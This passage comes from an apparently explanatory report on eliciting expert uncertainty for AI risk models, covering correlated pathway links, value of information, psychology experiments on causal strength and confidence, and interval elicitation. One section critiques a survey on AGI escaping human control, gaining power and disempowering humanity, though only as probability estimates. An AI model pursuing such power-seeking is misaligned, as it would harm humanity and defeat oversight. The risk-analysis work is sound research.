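Here r is the correlation between the expert's uncertainties about the two links, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, which measure imprecision. Precision affects the expected result only through the last term, which is zero if the uncertainties are uncorrelated or if the expert is certain about either link. The term can also be negative. As Touzet and colleagues point out, advances in AI might make attacks more sophisticated but also improve defensive tools. An expert who has underestimated AI may have set the chance of writing working attack code too low and the chance of escaping detection too high. In that case, treating the links as independent overstates the risk.

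Positive correlation is probably more common within an AI-assisted attack, because one model may write the phishing email, find the software flaw and produce the code that exploits it. Experts who underestimate the model's general skill at planning or programming will underestimate it at each of these steps. They may also have judged every step from the same benchmark scores, so a mistake about what those scores mean for real attacks would affect every estimate. A pump and a valve in a power station usually share fewer causes of failure, although an earthquake can break both.

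Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. They also describe the problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in such an argument and combine them as if the claims were independent. Ten claims at 95% each give about 60% confidence in the whole argument. If the same doubt applies to all ten, so that they are either all true or all false, the right figure is 95%.

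Asking experts directly about dependence is laborious because n links form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five links, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Even a full set of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how three or more links depend on one another jointly.

It is usually easier to name the shared unknown and ask about each step under each of its possible states, so that the expert never has to state a correlation. An expert might give a 25% chance that the model can work without human help. If it can, each step has a 34% chance of success, and if it can't, 2%. The mean for each step is still 10%, but the chance of completing all five is now about 0.0011, over a hundred times the figure for independent steps. With two states, five steps need 11 answers, one for the chance that the model can work alone and two for each step.

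A Bayesian network can represent this by making the shared unknown a parent of every step. Touzet and colleagues also recommend copulas, functions that combine a separate distribution for each link into one joint distribution. A copula requires the full distribution for each link, so best guesses alone aren't enough.

### New evidence, thresholds and further tests

Precision also matters when new results come in, as it did for A and B. Suppose testers try one step once and succeed. D's estimate for that step rises from 0.10 to 2/11, or 0.18, while E's rises from 0.10 to 11/101, or 0.11. These are the second fractions in the two products above, because carrying a shared unknown along a pathway takes the same calculation as updating on a test result.

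If the five links depend on the same unknown, the one success raises the estimate for all of them. D's estimate for the whole attack rises fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002, while E's rises by about 43%. If the links are independent, the success raises the estimate only for the step tested, and the estimate for the whole attack rises by 82% for D and 9% for E. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to treat expert judgements as starting beliefs and update them with each new model evaluation.

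Precision also affects the chance of crossing a threshold, as it did for the developer who had promised safeguards above 60%. Experts D and E both expect 10%, but D's distribution gives a 13% chance of exceeding a 20% threshold for a single step, while E's gives 0.3%. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare the results of risk models with thresholds set in advance. If the rule limits expected risk, the precision of independent links doesn't affect whether a developer passes. If the developer must instead be 95% sure of staying below a 20% limit, E's answer would pass and D's would fail.

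Touzet and colleagues reproduce a more detailed version of this choice, a 1996 scale of ways to treat uncertainty by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At level 3, an analyst gives a single best estimate. At level 4, the analyst draws one curve showing the chance of losses above each size, which mixes randomness in the world with lack of knowledge. At level 5, the analyst draws several curves, and the distance between them represents how much the experts or other sources differ. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. An analyst who has collected only best guesses can't show how unsure each expert is, even by drawing a curve for every expert.

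The value of information is the amount by which a test would improve a decision on average. Suppose a developer expects one attack attempt, which succeeds if a single step does. A successful attack would cost $1 million, and safeguards that would prevent it cost $200,000. The safeguards are worth buying only if the step's chance of success is above 20%. D and E both expect a 10% chance, which means an average loss of $100,000, so neither would buy the safeguards.

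A perfect test of the success rate would change the decision only if the true rate were above 20%. The average saving from such a test is about $10,700 under D's distribution and $36 under E's. Paying $5,000 for a very accurate test therefore makes sense for a developer who shares D's view, but not for one who shares E's. The experts' best guesses alone would not show this difference.

### Multiplying strength by confidence

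An analyst may be tempted to multiply strength by confidence, as with the two parts of a Z-number. Suppose an expert gives each of five links a strength of 0.8, meaning that the next step follows 80% of the time, and a confidence of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 for each link and 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, for the pathway. The strengths alone give 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

If the expert meant 0.5 as a rating of the evidence, the analyst has divided the risk by 32 because the expert doesn't know much. The calculation treats ignorance as absence of effect, even though the expert may think the true strength could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95.

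This error makes poorly studied pathways look safe, and it grows with every link. It also makes new research appear to raise the risk. If new studies confirmed the strength of 0.8 and raised the expert's confidence to 0.9, the result would rise from 0.01 to 0.19, even though the expert's strength estimates had not changed. For a link that reduces risk, such as a safeguard that blocks attacks, the error overstates the risk by making the safeguard look weaker.

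Weak evidence for an estimate can be a good reason to change it. If similar steps in other attacks succeed 60% of the time, an analyst might move a poorly supported estimate of 0.8 part of the way towards 0.6. Moving it towards zero would make sense only if similar links usually turned out to have no effect.

Multiplication is right when the confidence figure is existence confidence and a missing link means that the next step can't happen. Even then, the analyst has to know whether the links exist independently of each other and whether something else could complete the step. The same two numbers can give four different answers:

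| What a confidence of 0.5 means | Calculation | Chance of the whole pathway |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is weak, but 0.8 is still the expert's mean | 0.8⁵ | 0.33 |
| Each link has its own 50% chance of existing, and the step fails without it | (0.5 × 0.8)⁵ | 0.01 |
| As above, but the step succeeds 30% of the time without the link | (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3)⁵ | 0.05 |
| One unknown fact decides whether all five links exist, and the steps fail without them | 0.5 × 0.8⁵ | 0.16 |

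The first row assumes that the links are independent. If the expert's doubts about the five strengths are positively correlated, the figure is somewhat higher than 0.33.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" analysis

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that people overestimate the risk of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, because they neglect uncertainty about the individual steps. The essay won a prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held to find considerations that could change its views on AI (Open Philanthropy, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023).

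Bates adapted a six-step pathway from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave one probability for each step, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
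| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI that is aligned (pursues the goals people intend) is much harder to build than attractive but misaligned AGI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gains the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
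| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from multiplying the steps.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when typical estimates suggest there should be many. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers to get a "synthetic" forecast. The headline figure was 1.6%. Of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts, about half were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher.

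The essay's explanation is that low and high draws don't cancel out. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. This is correct for a typical forecast, and three of the four outcomes in the earlier example were below 10%. But the average of the four was still 25%, because the one high outcome made up for the three low ones.

Parameter uncertainty didn't lower the expected risk in the survey either. The simple average of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts was about 9.7%, and multiplying the simple average answers to the six questions also gives about 9.7%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using another kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, which converts n probabilities into odds, takes the nth root of their product and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the answers to each question this way and then multiplying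 the results gives 18.7%, while averaging the synthetic forecasts this way gives 1.6%.

The 1.6% would be a bad basis for a bet. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the geometric mean of odds is again about 1.6%, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%. An insurer who covered many such cases and charged for a 1.6% risk would soon go bankrupt. The geometric mean has better support as a way to combine several forecasters' opinions about one question, but calculating the expected loss from a set of possible risks requires the simple average.

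Bates emphasises the distribution more than the 1.6%, and warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about each step is this large. A planner might want one strategy for a world where the risk is below 3% and another for a world where it is above 35%, and would benefit from knowing which world this is. Bates finds that, of the steps that lead to an out-of-control AGI, the fifth, whether people could contain it, best distinguishes the two worlds. The experts and the full group also differ most on this step. Looking for the most informative step is a sound use of the value of information, provided that the distribution represents what people don't know about the risk.

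That is doubtful, because Bates did not ask respondents how unsure they were. The spread comes entirely from disagreement between them. The method would have shown no uncertainty if all 42 people had answered 50% while having no idea, and a great deal if they had all been certain of different answers. Bates left out questions about ranges on purpose, because the method would generate the distributions. Some respondents said they couldn't answer accurately without ranges, since they thought a high value and a low value were both plausible but nothing in between was.

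Mixing answers from different people also removes any connection between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Their own forecasts are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Drawing each step from either person at random gives an average of 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Most of the mixed forecasts combine optimism about some steps with pessimism about others, a view that neither person holds. In the real survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a simple average of about 17.3%. Mixing ignores the effect of a shared unknown and nearly halves the expected risk, to 9.7%.

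The reply is that a pool of answers can represent the research community's collective uncertainty, and that the dependence between answers was too weak to overturn the conclusion. Most correlations were small, and the stronger ones mainly involved the question about alignment. Shortening the pathway from six steps to four, by merging steps that might be correlated, made extremely low forecasts rarer but hardly changed the 1.6%. Even without any mixing, the geometric mean is only about 2.3%.

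This is a reasonable defence of the lopsided shape, which appears whenever people multiply several very uncertain probabilities, but it doesn't justify treating disagreement between people as a measure of each person's uncertainty. The claim that the risk is probably below 3% is also not very secure. Bates found that only 35% to 40% of forecasts fell below that level among the 14 experts and in a version built from adjusted estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers. Trimming extreme answers from the full survey raises the 1.6% to about 7%, so much of the result depends on a few people who gave very low probabilities. The survey can't distinguish a respondent who was sure that a step was nearly impossible from one who was guessing, but asking for a confidence rating at each step could have.

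## Experiments on judging causal strength and confidence

A confidence rating beside each of Bates's questions would have helped only if respondents could keep their doubts from affecting their first answer. Psychologists have studied whether people can do this, mostly by showing them data about an invented cause and asking how strong the cause is and how confident they are. These experiments are the closest to a direct test of separate questions, but the main ones asked everyone both questions, so they can't show what adding the confidence question changes.

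### Cases in which a cause can show its effect

Suppose 64 people take a mineral, and afterwards all 64 have a headache. If 48 of them already had one, a headache caused by the mineral could be seen only in the other 16. Liljeholm and Cheng (2009), in *The Influence of Virtual Sample Size on Confidence and Causal-Strength Judgments*, call the number of people in whom an effect could be seen, here 16, the virtual sample size. For a mineral that might relieve headaches, the virtual sample is the people who have a headache at the start.

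| Headaches before | Headaches after | Virtual sample size | Difference | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 48 | 0.75 | 1 |

Causal power is 1 in both rows because everyone who could get a headache got one. But 48 clear cases are better evidence than 16, so people should be more confident about the second row. The same applies to the easy step in the earlier table. Attackers succeed at it 90% of the time without AI, so only about 10 in 100 attempts can show whether AI helps, compared with 99 for the rare step.

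Liljeholm and Cheng wanted to explain why, in earlier experiments, people's strength ratings rose with the difference when causal power stayed the same, and rose with causal power when the difference stayed the same. Neither measure accounts for both findings.

Buehner and Cheng had proposed an answer in 1997, the conflation hypothesis, which holds that people work out causal power but mix their confidence into their ratings. Buehner and Cheng had asked participants "how strongly they thought" that certain rays made a virus mutate, and "strongly" could describe either the rays' effect or the participant's belief. For a given causal power and number of patients, a smaller difference means a smaller virtual sample. Doubt therefore lowers ratings when the difference is small, so the ratings seem to follow the difference.

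Lober and Shanks thought instead that people use a version of the difference that gives less weight to what happens without the cause. If so, the number of patients shouldn't affect the ratings as long as the proportions stay the same.

### Strength ratings alongside confidence ratings

In the first experiment, 52 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each judged 12 groups of 16 or 64 patients. Half the students judged whether minerals produced headaches, and half whether they relieved them. For each group, the students first saw the patients before treatment and rated how confident they would be in any result from that group. Then they saw the same patients after treatment and either ticked a box for "no influence" or gave a number. Students judging whether minerals produced headaches estimated how many of 100 people without headaches would get one from the mineral. Liljeholm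 and Cheng chose this wording because people are less likely to confuse a count of patients with their own certainty. Finally, the students rated their confidence again.

The second experiment, with 38 students, dropped the opening confidence question and asked how confident they were in their strength answer. The table gives the average ratings where causal power was 1, so that the strength answer should have been 100 every time:

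| Share of patients who could show an effect | Strength, first experiment | Strength, second experiment | Final confidence, first experiment | Confidence, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61 | 61 | 50 | 66 |
| 75% | 86 | 88 | 74 | 79 |
| 100% | 95 | 97 | 82 | 90 |

Even when students could record their doubts in a separate confidence question, their average strength ratings still fell well below causal power where few patients could show an effect. Dropping one of the two confidence questions made almost no difference to the strength ratings. However, both experiments asked for confidence after every strength answer, so they can't show whether ratings would have fallen even further below causal power without a confidence question. Testing that would require randomly assigning some people to answer only the strength question.

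Many students did keep the two judgements apart, although the averages don't show it. The most common numerical answer matched causal power in every condition of both experiments. In the first, 21 of 50 students gave a strength of 100 both when 4 patients could show the effect and when 64 could, while their average confidence rose from 49 to 91. Liljeholm and Cheng also compared a weak cause with plenty of evidence to a strong cause with little. Average strength rose from 26 for the weak cause to 56 for the strong one, while confidence fell from 66 to 44. In the second experiment, strength rose by 32 points and confidence fell by 9, although a fall that small could be due to chance.

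The best evidence that other students mixed strength and confidence is that going from 16 patients to 64 raised the average strength rating from 47 to 53 in both experiments, although neither the difference nor causal power depends on the number of patients. Liljeholm and Cheng also point to weaker evidence, a correlation across conditions (0.72 for weak causes and 0.89 for strong ones). The less confident students were before they saw any results, the further their strength ratings fell below causal power. But for a fixed causal power, the share of patients who can show an effect determines the difference and also strongly affects confidence. The correlation would therefore appear even if students had reported the difference, as some did. Of the 208 ratings in the first two rows of the table for the first experiment, 27 equalled the difference exactly and 99 equalled causal power.

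Lowering the strength estimate somewhat when there are few cases is also statistically sound. If every strength from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, the average estimate should be 83% after four successes in four cases and 98% after 64 in 64, so a student who answers 83 after four successes isn't confusing strength with confidence. But this can't explain the whole pattern. In two conditions of the first experiment, a mineral gave headaches to all 16 patients who didn't already have one. Students rated its strength at 91 on average when those 16 were the whole group, but at 53 when another 48 patients already had headaches. Their confidence before seeing the results was also lower in the second case, at 39 against 69. The proportion of patients who could show an effect evidently mattered as well as the number. Liljeholm and Cheng suggest that widespread headaches made students suspect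 some other cause.

These experiments suggest that asking experts for their confidence separately won't reliably prevent double counting in risk models, such as expert C's in the earlier example.

Cyrzon's 2016 master's thesis at the University of Sydney, *The effect of difficulty manipulation on confidence in causal strength judgments*, combined the conflation hypothesis with the hard-easy effect, a tendency to overestimate probabilities when a judgement is difficult and underestimate them when it is easy. Cyrzon modified an earlier causal-strength task to remove a bias, and made judgements harder by using smaller samples. The difference and causal power each explained part of the ratings. Participants also consistently rated preventive causes as stronger than generative ones, especially in small samples, which Cyrzon interprets as a hard-easy effect.

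This gives the conflation hypothesis little support. If ambiguity were the only problem, clear and separate questions should have produced ratings that matched causal power. The gap between preventive and generative causes isn't clear evidence for the hard-easy effect either, because people may overrate preventive causes or discount generative ones. Liljeholm and Cheng found a gap in the same direction in their first experiment, with averages of 54 and 46, but no reliable gap in their second.

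### Whether a link exists and how strong it is

Griffiths and Tenenbaum explained Buehner and Cheng's results differently, arguing that participants had been judging whether a link exists at all. Their model, causal support, compares how well the data fit diagrams with and without the causal arrow.

In the attack example, suppose analysts know that attackers succeed 30% of the time without AI. They think there is a 50% chance that AI assistance helps, and if it does, they consider every success rate above 30% equally likely. If assisted attackers then succeed in 5 of 10 attempts, the probability that the link exists rises only to about 54%. If they succeed in 50 of 100 attempts, it rises to about 99.9%, although the observed gain is 20 percentage points in both cases. Someone who answers "how strong is the link?" with a higher number in the second case may be reporting their confidence that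 the link exists, not its strength.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum regarded combining strength and reliability as rational, not as a mistake caused by bad wording. In a passage that Liljeholm and Cheng quote, they wrote that "rational causal inferences should combine both factors". Liljeholm and Cheng reply that if people could only give a combined judgement, fewer of their students would have matched causal power exactly while their confidence varied. This counts against the claim that people can't separate the two, but it doesn't show that they do so without being asked, or that a combined judgement is useless. Someone deciding whether to take the mineral may reasonably want a combined judgement, while an analyst building a risk model needs the two separately because the model will combine them.

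The strength question in these experiments also recorded whether students thought a mineral had any effect. Students who doubted that it did could tick "no influence", which Liljeholm and Cheng scored as a strength of zero. In the first experiment, students did this in 78 of 624 ratings. Forty of those came from the 104 ratings in which the mineral was weak and few patients could show an effect. Average strength in those conditions therefore mixes estimates of the size of an effect with decisions that there was none. Liljeholm and Cheng accept that the box may have drawn students' attention to whether an effect existed and affected the numbers they gave.

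Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, compared the two kinds of question. They showed 73 American adults how many genes were active in 16 strands of DNA exposed to a protein and in 16 unexposed strands. Participants then judged how likely it was that a gene's activation was due to the protein, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 new strands would change after exposure. They gave a best estimate and a 90% range for each judgement.

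The first two questions produced similar best estimates and ranges of similar average width. Predictions about new strands were lower than the strength ratings and had wider ranges than either of the other answers. So asking people to apply a causal link to new cases changed their answers more than switching from "how strong" to "how likely" did. However, the questions always came in the same order, with the prediction last.

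The wording didn't isolate existence, so the similar answers to the first two questions don't show that people can't tell existence from strength. Suppose the protein raises the share of active genes from 25% to 50%. About half of the active genes in the exposed strands would have been active anyway. A participant who is certain that the protein works could reasonably give a 50% chance that it caused a particular gene's activation. An existence question should ask whether the protein activates any genes that would otherwise have stayed inactive.

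### Causes that people had no chance to test

Virtual sample size can be zero, as in experiments on blocking. People first learn that one cue, A, always leads to an outcome, then see A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same outcome. Since A would have produced the outcome anyway, they learn nothing about X, and the formula for causal power gives 0 ÷ 0. The same problem arises in a cyberattack if a stolen administrator's password always gets attackers in. If attackers with both the password and AI get in every time too, the results don't show whether the AI would have helped attackers without a password.

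Psychologists have long disagreed about why people in these experiments give X low ratings. People may fail to form an association between X and the outcome, or they may realise they can't tell whether X causes it. In *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite reasoned that people who can't tell should base their ratings on how common the outcome is in general. In two experiments, participants did rate X as a more likely cause when most of the other cues led to the outcome. When asked directly in a third experiment, participants said they were uncertain about X.

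The confidence question clearly adds information here. The rating of X depended partly on what other cues did, so an analyst who saw only that rating could mistake a guess from the general rate for a finding about X. The certainty rating helps the analyst avoid this mistake, but a better estimate of X's strength would require a test of X alone.

People may not always reach their rating by reasoning in this way. *The Redundancy Effect in Human Causal Learning*, a 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, concludes that learning driven by surprising outcomes also matters when the evidence is ambiguous. An expert might therefore have a feeling about an untested cause without being able to say what evidence it comes from.

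### Middling ratings and unusual causes

An expert who places a cause halfway along a scale may think it is moderately strong, or may be unsure whether it is a cause at all. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested both explanations in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022). They first reanalysed four studies in which people rated the causes of a particular event on a graded scale. Most ratings were all-or-nothing, but some fell in between. In a poster on an early version of this analysis, *Are causal judgments graded?*, they describe ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Rounding every rating to one of three values kept 92% to 95% of the variation.

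O'Neill and colleagues then ran two experiments with confidence ratings. In the first, people tended to give middling ratings when they were unsure and all-or-nothing ratings when they were confident. In the second, confidence again explained some of the variation, but the number of candidate causes, how they combined and how usual they were still affected the ratings after allowing for confidence. Middling ratings therefore reflected both uncertainty and intermediate causal strength. O'Neill and colleagues also report in the poster that people gave some middling ratings with high confidence, which a single scale could not have distinguished from guesses. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) also argue from a review of the psychological literature that people think of causes in degrees.

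How usual a cause is, which psychologists call its normality, can affect ratings of both causal strength and confidence. For *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,020 people online and analysed the answers of 2,902. Each read six short stories. In one, Joe wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another, and he draws both. Participants saw how common each colour was, and rated the extent to which Joe won because of the green ball and their confidence in that answer.

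When Joe needed both balls to win, people rated the green ball as more of a cause, and were slightly more confident, if green balls were rare. When either ball was enough, both ratings tended to rise as green balls became more common. The effects on confidence were small. Confidence averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 and varied between roughly 0.82 and 0.86 across the combinations of probabilities, while causal ratings varied between about 0.60 and 0.75.

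O'Neill and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people imagine the event happening in other ways. Suppose Joe needs both a green ball and a blue ball to win, and draws green 30% of the time and blue 60% of the time. In the imagined versions where he draws green, people check whether he wins, which he does 60% of the time. In the versions where he doesn't draw green, they check whether he loses, which he always does. The average score for the green ball is (0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 1) = 0.88. If he draws green 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.64 and the standard deviation across imagined versions rises from 0.32 to 0.48. *Modeling confidence in causal judgments* (2024), the journal version of the study, concludes that people are more confident when the effect of the cause varies less across the possibilities they imagine.

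A different model best predicted the causal ratings. In a 2021 workshop version, O'Neill and colleagues report that when either ball was enough to win, this model's predictions for confidence correlated negatively with the actual confidence ratings (−0.42). This suggests that the causal and confidence ratings don't simply measure the same thing.

An important limitation in applying this study's measure of confidence to AI risk is that participants knew the rules of each game and every probability, so they had no epistemic uncertainty about how strongly a ball affected the result. Their doubts must have been about something else, such as how to divide the credit for a win. By contrast, an expert on AI misuse may be unsure whether AI assistance changes an attacker's chances at all.

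### From laboratory tasks to AI risk pathways

Most of these participants were students or members of the public judging one or two causes in a simple invented setting. The findings about wording are the most likely to carry over to AI experts, since "how strong is the link?" is as ambiguous to a security researcher as to a student. Asking how many of 100 attempts would succeed with assistance, and then how confident the expert is in that number, avoids some of the ambiguity. The choice of scale also affects ratings. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) reports two experiments in which a cue had no effect on the outcome. People gave the cue higher causal ratings on a scale that ran only from zero upwards than on one that also allowed negative effects. Expert B could not have used a scale starting at zero to record the possibility that assistance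 lowers an attacker's success by 10 points.

Experts might also rate a link as weaker when they are unsure of it, as people in the experiments did, but the size of this discount could be quite different. Experts trained in probability might discount less than students, while those facing an unfamiliar kind of attack might discount more. Even a modest discount at every link would add up along a pathway, but none of the experiments asked people to judge a chain of links, so they don't show whether experts would make the same discount at every step.

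Students in the headache experiments also had a clear basis for their confidence, because they could count the patients. Experts on biological attacks usually have no such cases to count and must reason from analogies and theory. The students could report that 4 cases are weaker evidence than 64, but that is little evidence about whether an expert can judge how far to trust an analogy. The findings on normality are even harder to apply. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, distinguish judging what caused a single outcome from judging what causes outcomes of that kind. The ball games concern single past outcomes, but risk modelling requires judging the general effect of AI assistance on future attacks.

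Confidence ratings can also fail to reveal mistakes about how causes are related. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort and colleagues found that people had low confidence when they drew overly cautious conclusions, but not when they treated independent factors as related or failed to see that finding one cause of an event makes another less likely. If AI experts make the same mistakes, an analyst who rechecks only the links with low confidence ratings will miss them.

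## Experiments on asking for ranges and confidence

The students in the headache experiments rated their confidence on a scale with no outcome to check it against, so nobody could tell whether a rating of 60 was too high. If an expert instead gives a range and the chance that it contains the true value, researchers can score the answer. They have compared several ways of asking for such ranges, mostly for quantities such as disease rates.

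### The four-step question

The organiser usually sets the confidence level in advance, asking for a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the true value, and perhaps for a best guess as well. People tend to give ranges that are much too narrow, which psychologists call overconfidence. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

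The four-step question lets the expert choose the coverage. For the attack step, it could read:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible average number of successes per 100 assisted attempts?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true number?

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains why the question is designed this way. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving useless limits such as 0 and 100. The lowest and highest values come first so that experts consider extreme cases before they give a best guess. An answer below 50% at the last step would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside the range, which people rarely believe about a range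 they have just given. IDEA, which Murray and colleagues adapted for AI-enabled cyberattacks, uses this question for quantities.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the method in three studies. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but those studies used different people and questions, which may account for some of the difference.

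The second and third studies make a fairer comparison. They test the four-step question against a three-step one that asks for the lowest value, the highest value and a best guess, but fixes in advance how confident experts should be that their range contains the true value. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large. This is good reason to prefer the four-step question when the extra answer takes little effort, but lower overconfidence doesn't show that the experts' best guesses became more accurate.

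### Why the wording changes the range

In five experiments, reported in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found that people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. When people estimated how likely a 90% range was to contain the answer, they sometimes said 50% or less, and the ranges contained it even less often than they estimated.

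An expert might give 40% to 60% for assisted success whatever confidence level the organiser requests. An organiser who asked for a 90% range would then record 90% confidence, although the expert, if asked, might put the chance that the range contains the true value at only 50%. The fourth step collects that lower figure. Teigen and Jørgensen found less overconfidence when people gave 50% ranges or chose a range without a set confidence level. A 2007 study by Budescu and Du suggests asking for 70% ranges as a simpler remedy. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that people's 90% ranges in that study were too narrow and their 50% ranges too wide, but their 70% ranges were about right.

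People also judge a range better than they produce one. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which asking people how likely a given range was to contain the answer almost eliminated overconfidence. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) had suggested that the difference arises because people handle the cases they remember without bias, but wrongly assume that a few cases look just like the whole population.

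For example, an expert may remember four attack campaigns with success rates between 40% and 60%, and give that as the range for all such campaigns. But the lowest and highest of n randomly chosen cases enclose, on average, only this share of the population:

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

If somebody else supplies a range, the expert can count how many of the four remembered campaigns fall inside it. That gives a rough answer that is right on average. In a computer simulation of this process by Hansson and colleagues, the simulated people were extremely overconfident when they produced ranges but hardly overconfident when they assessed probabilities.

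If this explanation is right, it limits what the four-step question can achieve. Experts who build a range from four remembered cases will find all four inside it when they judge how likely it is to contain the true value. An organiser could avoid this by asking each expert to judge a colleague's range.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible values into intervals and asked people how likely each interval was to contain the answer. This led to less overprecision than asking for a 90% range, and people who did it first also considered more values when later asked for a range. With intervals of ten percentage points, though, the attack step would need ten answers instead of four.

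Asking for the two ends of a range separately also reduces overconfidence. Soll and Klayman compared a request for an 80% range with two requests, one for a value that the truth was 90% likely to exceed and one for a value that it was 90% likely to fall below. Both versions leave a 10% chance on each side, so they should produce the same range, but people were less overconfident with the two requests. Soll and Klayman suggested that people search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight. Asking separately probably can't explain the advantage that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found, because the three-step question also asks for both ends.

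Some of the overconfidence may come from trying to be useful, since a range from 5% to 95% is probably right but hardly informative. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they give an estimate. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue similarly that asking for a range rewards precision in a way that other questions don't. If they are right, the fourth step lets an expert give a usefully narrow range and then admit that it may well be wrong.

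The designers of the four-step question also hoped that thinking about the extremes would improve the best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 550 Canadian and American adults. The questions included what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head and what percentage of other respondents had petted a cat in the last three days. Everyone gave a lowest value, a highest value, their confidence that the true value lay between them, and a best guess. Half gave the best guess first and half gave it last.

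The average error was about 22 percentage points when the best guess came first and about 20 when it came last. Only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, and Mandel and colleagues conclude that scepticism about the benefit is warranted. But the error was smaller with the best guess last in all nine, and the combined effect was 0.285 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453), so a small benefit from this order seems likely. We can't tell from these experiments whether the coverage question itself helped, because everyone answered it.

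*More-Or-Less Elicitation* reports a bigger change to the procedure. People make a series of choices on a computer, which then works out the range of values their choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, this method led to much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses than asking people to name values directly. So the form of a question can improve best guesses, but this method replaces the direct estimate rather than adding a question about confidence.

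### Rescaling to a common coverage

If one expert gives a 50% range and another gives an 80% range, an analyst has to convert them to the same coverage before comparing or combining them. Hemming and colleagues' method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the desired coverage divided by the stated coverage. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50%, with a range from 40% to 60% and a stated coverage of 50%. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst calculates:

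lower end = 50 − (50 − 40) × (90 ÷ 50) = 32

upper end = 50 + (60 − 50) × (90 ÷ 50) = 68

This assumes that the probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, so that a range twice as wide always has twice the coverage. It also implies that the true value can't be below 30% or above 70%, because a range of that width would already have 100% coverage. With other shapes, the range has to widen more:

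| Assumed shape | Width multiplied by | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.80 | 32% to 68% |
| Bell curve (normal distribution) | 2.44 | 26% to 74% |
| Sharp peak with long tails (double exponential) | 3.32 | 17% to 83% |

In this example, attackers without AI succeed 30% of the time. With a flat distribution, the 90% range excludes the possibility that AI assistance makes no difference, but with a bell curve it doesn't. The expert's four answers are the same in each row, so this difference comes only from the analyst's choice of distribution.

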